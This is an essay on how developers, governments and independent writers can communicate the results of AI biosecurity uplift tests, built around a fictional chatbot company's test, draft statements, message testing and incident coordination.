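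In 2007, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which later reviewed the bird flu papers, wrote *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, guidance for scientists whose findings others might misuse. It asks them to weigh the risks and benefits of releasing a finding, then decide what to release, when and to whom. They might add context, remove a detail, wait until an agreed condition is met or limit who sees the work. The guidance also asks them to consider how the public might misunderstand the finding and whether the news could become sensational. It suggests preparing answers to likely questions, such as whether the research ever put the public at risk, and finding a trusted outsider to write an editorial.

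NSABB reported no test of these tools either. One of them, limiting access to people with a "need to know", later proved unworkable in the bird flu dispute because no agency would run it. The guidance also encourages scientists to "reassure the public" that they are working responsibly. A writer who sets out to reassure may leave out the facts most likely to worry people.

### Three statements about one test

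Suppose a company called Calder is about to release a chatbot, Calder 3. It gives 60 people with biology degrees written exercises in planning harmless laboratory work. Half can use Calder 3 and the internet, while the other half can use only the internet. Outside experts mark the plans out of 100 without knowing who used the chatbot. Calder has decided beforehand that a gain of 20 points or more would count as serious help.

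The chatbot group scores 12 points higher, with a plausible range from 2 to 22. Calder defines serious help as a gain of at least 20 points. It could rule that out for its previous model, which produced a gain of 3 points with a range from −7 to 13, but it can't for the new model because the new range includes 20.

Calder could announce this in an alarming way:

> Our new AI can enable trained scientists to build biological weapons. Experts are terrified by what they saw, and millions of lives are at stake. No safeguard can stop a determined attacker, and the world is not ready.

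It could also be falsely reassuring:

> Calder 3 is safe. Our experts tested it thoroughly and found no evidence that it could help anyone make a biological weapon. Our filters block every dangerous request, so the public has nothing to worry about.

The alarming version uses "can" although the question is unsettled, and it presents scientists as the danger. Its claim that no safeguard works encourages fatalism in most readers and might encourage an attacker. The reassuring version misstates the evidence, because a 12-point gain is some evidence of help, though weak. It also uses the word "every", which a single failure of the filters would disprove.

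A sound version needs more words:

1. We asked 60 people with biology degrees to plan harmless laboratory work, and those who used our new chatbot, Calder 3, did better than those who had only the internet.
2. They scored about 12 points higher out of 100, but the true gain could be anywhere from 2 to 22, so we can't rule out the 20 points that we had defined in advance as serious help.
3. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the test does not show that Calder 3 would enable anyone to make a weapon, and it is no reason to suspect people who study or work in biology.
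4. We have added filters that refuse dangerous biology requests, and because filters sometimes fail, an outside team is testing ours and will publish what it finds.
5. Households don't need to do anything new, but if Calder 3 gives you an answer that worries you, please send it to us privately instead of posting it, and if you run a laboratory or supply DNA, ask us for the security briefing.
6. We will publish the results of a larger test by 1 March, whatever they show.

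The statement opens with what people did in Calder's test. Saying who took part, and what the comparison group used instead of the chatbot, makes the result harder to shorten to "AI can build weapons". The phrase "people with biology degrees" also makes clear that the finding isn't about complete beginners. Calder leaves out the exercises and the best answers. But someone who reads only the first sentence won't know why the test matters, so the headline has to explain why: "Calder can't rule out that its new chatbot would give trained people serious help with dangerous biology".

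Calder expresses its uncertainty as a range because, in experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, giving numerical uncertainty reduced trust in speakers only slightly. It mentions the 20-point threshold because a company that chose its threshold after seeing the results could make almost any result look safe. The threshold is still a judgement. Calder shouldn't try to convert 20 points on a planning exercise into a chance of an attack, because no such conversion is possible.

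**What it does not mean.** Readers may assume that a better plan leads to a working weapon, so Calder says that nobody tested the laboratory stage. The words about biologists could protect the profession or create a suspicion that readers didn't have, so Calder should test the statement with and without them.

**What Calder has done.** Mentioning the filters gives readers a reason to think that someone can reduce the danger. According to the EPPM, that should make them less likely to avoid the subject. Because the statement admits that filters fail, Calder won't have to retract its claim about them when one does. The statement doesn't explain how they fail, and the outside team should hold back any weakness that Calder hasn't yet fixed.

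**What others can do.** It is more honest for Calder to tell households that they have nothing new to do than to invent a task to satisfy CDC's principle of promoting action. Reporting dangerous answers privately is a small but real task, and it keeps them off social media. The briefing for laboratories and DNA suppliers is a form of tiered disclosure.

**When the next update comes.** Giving a date prepares readers for a change in Calder's assessment. "Whatever they show" commits the company to publishing even an embarrassing result. Calder should choose a date it can meet, because missing it would look like concealment.

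Calder's spokesperson also needs a version short enough to say aloud. The spokesperson can use this message map to answer a member of the public who asks, "Is the new chatbot dangerous?"

| Key message | Supporting facts |
|---|---|
| We can't rule out that our new chatbot would seriously help trained people with dangerous biology. | Sixty people took the test. The gain was about 12 points, but could be 2 or 22. Nobody did laboratory work. |
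| We have added filters. | They refuse dangerous requests. They sometimes fail. An outside team is testing them. |
| New results come out by 1 March. | The next test will be larger. We will publish it whatever it shows. We may change our safeguards afterwards. |

The key messages total 27 words. Covello also recommends at least three positive messages for every negative one, because upset people focus on bad news. Calder should not follow that advice here, because surrounding its one serious doubt with comforting facts would make the statement more like the falsely reassuring version.

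### What a government would say

A company can describe what its model did in a test, but a government is responsible for judging how likely an attack is and for dealing with one. Britain publishes part of that judgement in its National Risk Register, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks in a single entry.

The entry in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* begins by saying that terrorists, hostile states and criminals remain interested in such methods, but that terrorists are more likely to use knives, vehicles or improvised explosives. It says the UK has never had a large-scale deliberate CBRN incident. The biological scenarios don't name a germ. Most of the rest describes the emergency response and the recovery, which could be slow and costly.

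| Scale of CBRN attack | Average impact score | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | 5 (catastrophic) | 1–5% |
| Medium | 3 (moderate) | 5–25% |
| Smaller | 2 (limited) | 5–25% |

These figures are easy to misuse. They combine all four kinds of attack, so they don't give the chance of a biological one, and the two smaller British incidents in the entry involved a radioactive substance and a nerve agent. They also depend on the period covered. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the register assesses malicious risks over two years. If the risk stayed constant from year to year, 1% to 5% over two years would be about 5% to 23% over ten, which sounds much worse although the danger is the same.

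The guide also explains that the register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. It is not a forecast of a typical attack. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the assessments, but the government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version. The guide treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks, giving cyber attacks as its example. It doesn't show how much AI changes the chance of a biological attack.

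Even careful entries can be presented badly. The UK Cabinet Office's web page *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, which has an earlier version of the entry, shows an impact score of 5 (catastrophic) under that heading. In the 2025 register, smaller attacks score 2.

Official tone also varies. A UK government news story about a training exercise says a CBRN or explosives attack is "significantly less likely than a conventional attack" but remains a major threat. It adds that the emergency services performed well. The foreword to the government's annual progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), says biological risks "regularly top" the register and pose "an existential threat to our way of life", giving Covid-19 as its example. Readers could easily apply those words to terrorism, but the register lists pandemics separately, and the 2026 guide puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic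 at 5–25% over five years.

In the invented case, a British minister might say:

> Calder has told us it can't rule out that its new chatbot would give trained people serious help with dangerous biology. Government scientists have examined Calder's test and agree that it doesn't settle the question. A biological attack remains much less likely than one with a knife or a vehicle. We have asked hospitals to check that staff know how to report unusual illness. You do not need to do anything differently. We will publish our view of Calder's next results in March.

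The minister adds an independent check, a comparison with other attacks and a task for hospitals. If government scientists had only read Calder's press release, claiming an independent check would be false assurance, and the minister should instead say that the government has not yet examined the test. The statement gives no percentage because the register has none for biological attacks alone.

The minister also shouldn't expect the register to reach households. According to its web page, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is meant for people who plan for emergencies, and the government directs everyone else to a separate website, GOV.UK/Prepare.

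### An independent explainer

Many people will hear about a test like Calder's from someone who represents neither the company nor the government. Katelyn Jetelina, who writes the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, published an explainer in September 2026, during the week of alarm about AI and human extinction. The left-wing news site Portside carried it as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). Jetelina worked through the subject with Claire Dillavou, an epidemiologist with experience in the technology industry.

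She first asks, as many readers would have, whether the warnings were accurate, a way to raise share prices or a distraction from other complaints about AI. She answers "I don't know" and guesses that the truth is somewhere in the middle. She then separates what experts know from what they don't. AI speeds up work that used to take years of training, but people still have to do the physical work in a laboratory. Nobody knows how much of the difficulty of making a dangerous germ lies in knowledge and how much in skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts. She also lists benefits of AI, such as faster vaccine development and better diagnosis.

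Calder could borrow this structure, especially the separate section for what nobody knows. That section lets readers take the danger seriously without believing the evidence is complete.

The explainer is weaker on the five Anthropic cases. Jetelina introduces them by saying that "some people are already trying to use AI to do harm", although Anthropic had said it was not asserting harmful intent. She also names the agents and summarises each project by its most dangerous use, details that most readers didn't need. Her opening says that one researcher put the chance of humanity being wiped out by 2030 at over 10%, but the similar estimate Evan Hubinger gave that month was for the next decade. Independent writers avoid some suspicions, but they can still make a claim stronger when they repeat it.

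A developer can make such mistakes less likely by giving independent writers the full statement a day early, along with the names of outside reviewers they can call. It shouldn't ask to approve what they write. NSABB suggested an editorial by a trusted outsider for the same purpose, but readers may doubt an outsider the developer chose.

### Testing the draft

A hazard review comes first, because every later test shows the draft to more people. Calder could ask a biosecurity specialist, a police officer and someone with no scientific training to each write down what a hostile reader might learn from it. They should do this before discussing the draft, so that one confident reviewer doesn't sway the others. They also have to review the alarming and reassuring versions if volunteers will read those.

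A comprehension test comes next. Calder asks 100 people to explain the statement in their own words, then to answer a few questions:

- Did the test show that Calder 3 can help someone make a weapon?
- Did anyone do laboratory work?
- What, if anything, should you do now?
- When will there be more news?

Suppose 22 of the 100 people think Calder 3 scored 20 out of 100. The sentence about uncertainty contains too many numbers, so Calder splits it: "People using the chatbot scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale. Because the test was small, the real gain could be as little as 2 points or as much as 22. We had decided that a gain of 20 points would count as serious help, and we can't rule that out." Calder then tests the new wording on different people.

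A small test can catch a common misunderstanding, but it can't show that a misunderstanding is rare. Even if 30 readers all answered correctly, up to one in ten of the public might still get it wrong. Calder should also ask a few journalists to cut the statement to one sentence. If they keep changing "can't rule out" to "can", the wording needs more work. CDC recommends checking translations as well.

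Neither test shows how the statement affects people's feelings or trust. To measure that, researchers would randomly assign people to read the sound, alarming or reassuring version, or a Calder announcement about an unrelated feature. The last group is the control, which shows what people believe without the warning. Because all four texts come from Calder, opinions of the company wouldn't distort the comparison.

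| What to measure | Example, rated from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree) | Sign of trouble in the sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat | "AI could make a biological attack more likely" | As high as in the alarming version, or no higher than in the control group |
| Response efficacy | "Filters and checks on DNA orders can reduce the danger" | Lower than in the control group |
| Self-efficacy | "I know what to do if a chatbot gives me a dangerous answer" | No higher than in the control group |
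| Fatalism | "Nothing anyone does will affect whether an attack happens" | Higher than in the control group |
| Trust in biologists | "Most biologists do their research responsibly" | Lower than in the control group |

The researchers should also ask about trust in Calder, but a drop in trust wouldn't necessarily mean the statement had failed, because someone who learns that a company's product might be dangerous has a reason to trust the company less.

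Testing three versions against the control group on five measures requires 15 comparisons. If none of the versions had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. The researchers should therefore name one or two main outcomes in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

They also need to decide how much harm is acceptable, because "no significant fall in trust" may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect one. Suppose they will accept a fall of less than five percentage points in the share of people who trust biologists. With 1,200 people in each group and about 75% trusting biologists, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points. A measured fall of one point would be acceptable, since the true fall is unlikely to be more than 4.5 points, but if the measured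 fall were two points, the true fall could be 5.5, and Calder couldn't rule out serious harm from its warning.

Four groups of 1,200 make 4,800 people, far too many to keep an unreleased result secret. Researchers could avoid this by testing a template months earlier, with a fictional company and different numbers. The real statement would then need only a hazard review and a quick comprehension test. An independent group should run the experiment and publish it, because Calder has an interest in finding that the calmest wording works best. Afterwards, the researchers should tell participants that the company was fictional and that some versions were misleading.

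No survey of this kind can measure whether a warning attracts attackers, so Calder has to rely on the hazard review for that.

### Agreements before a real incident

Suppose that a year later, doctors in a port city report 12 patients with an illness they can't identify, and someone claims online that an attacker used Calder 3. The careful statement about the test is now of little use, because people want to know whether they are in danger. "Be first" has become important because, according to CDC, people often come to prefer the first source they hear.

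The organisations involved should agree beforehand who will speak about what. The health department could cover the illness and its treatment, the police any suspect, and Calder only its own model and records. Each speaker needs a trained deputy. The organisations also need a short list of people who approve statements, and a rule for what happens if one of them can't be reached. CDC counts late information, mixed messages from experts and public power struggles among its five pitfalls. Agencies that disagree about the evidence should still say so.

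The health department's first statement can be short: "Twelve people are ill. We don't know the cause, or whether AI played any part. If you were at the ferry terminal on Monday and have a fever, call this number. We will update you again at six o'clock." Calder should say that it is checking its records with the police, and it shouldn't deny involvement until it has finished.

An older CDC checklist warns that officials lose credibility if they aren't ready for "what if" questions. It also notes that people in no immediate danger will mentally rehearse advice meant for others, and may need something of their own to do. In this case, the health department could ask people who weren't at the terminal to keep the phone line free.

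Some of the early advice will probably be wrong. The Center for Health Security recommends telling people when, how and why advice changes, and acknowledging how they may feel. It also suggests admitting that "there is still so much we don't know". These recommendations come from studying past emergencies, and the suggested wording needs testing like any other. The health department might say: "Yesterday we asked people who were at the ferry terminal to watch for symptoms. Today we are asking them to come in for treatment, because two more passengers have fallen ill. Yesterday's advice did not go far enough, and we are sorry." The department should send this through the same channels to everyone who received the earlier advice, and mark the old version as out of date.

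The people in most danger may be the hardest to reach. In this case they would include ferry crews, cleaners and passengers who don't speak the local language. The health department can't know in advance that the terminal will matter, but it can add large employers and faith groups to its list of contacts and agree with each group on who will pass on urgent advice. Someone should call every number on the list twice a year, because contacts may have changed jobs.
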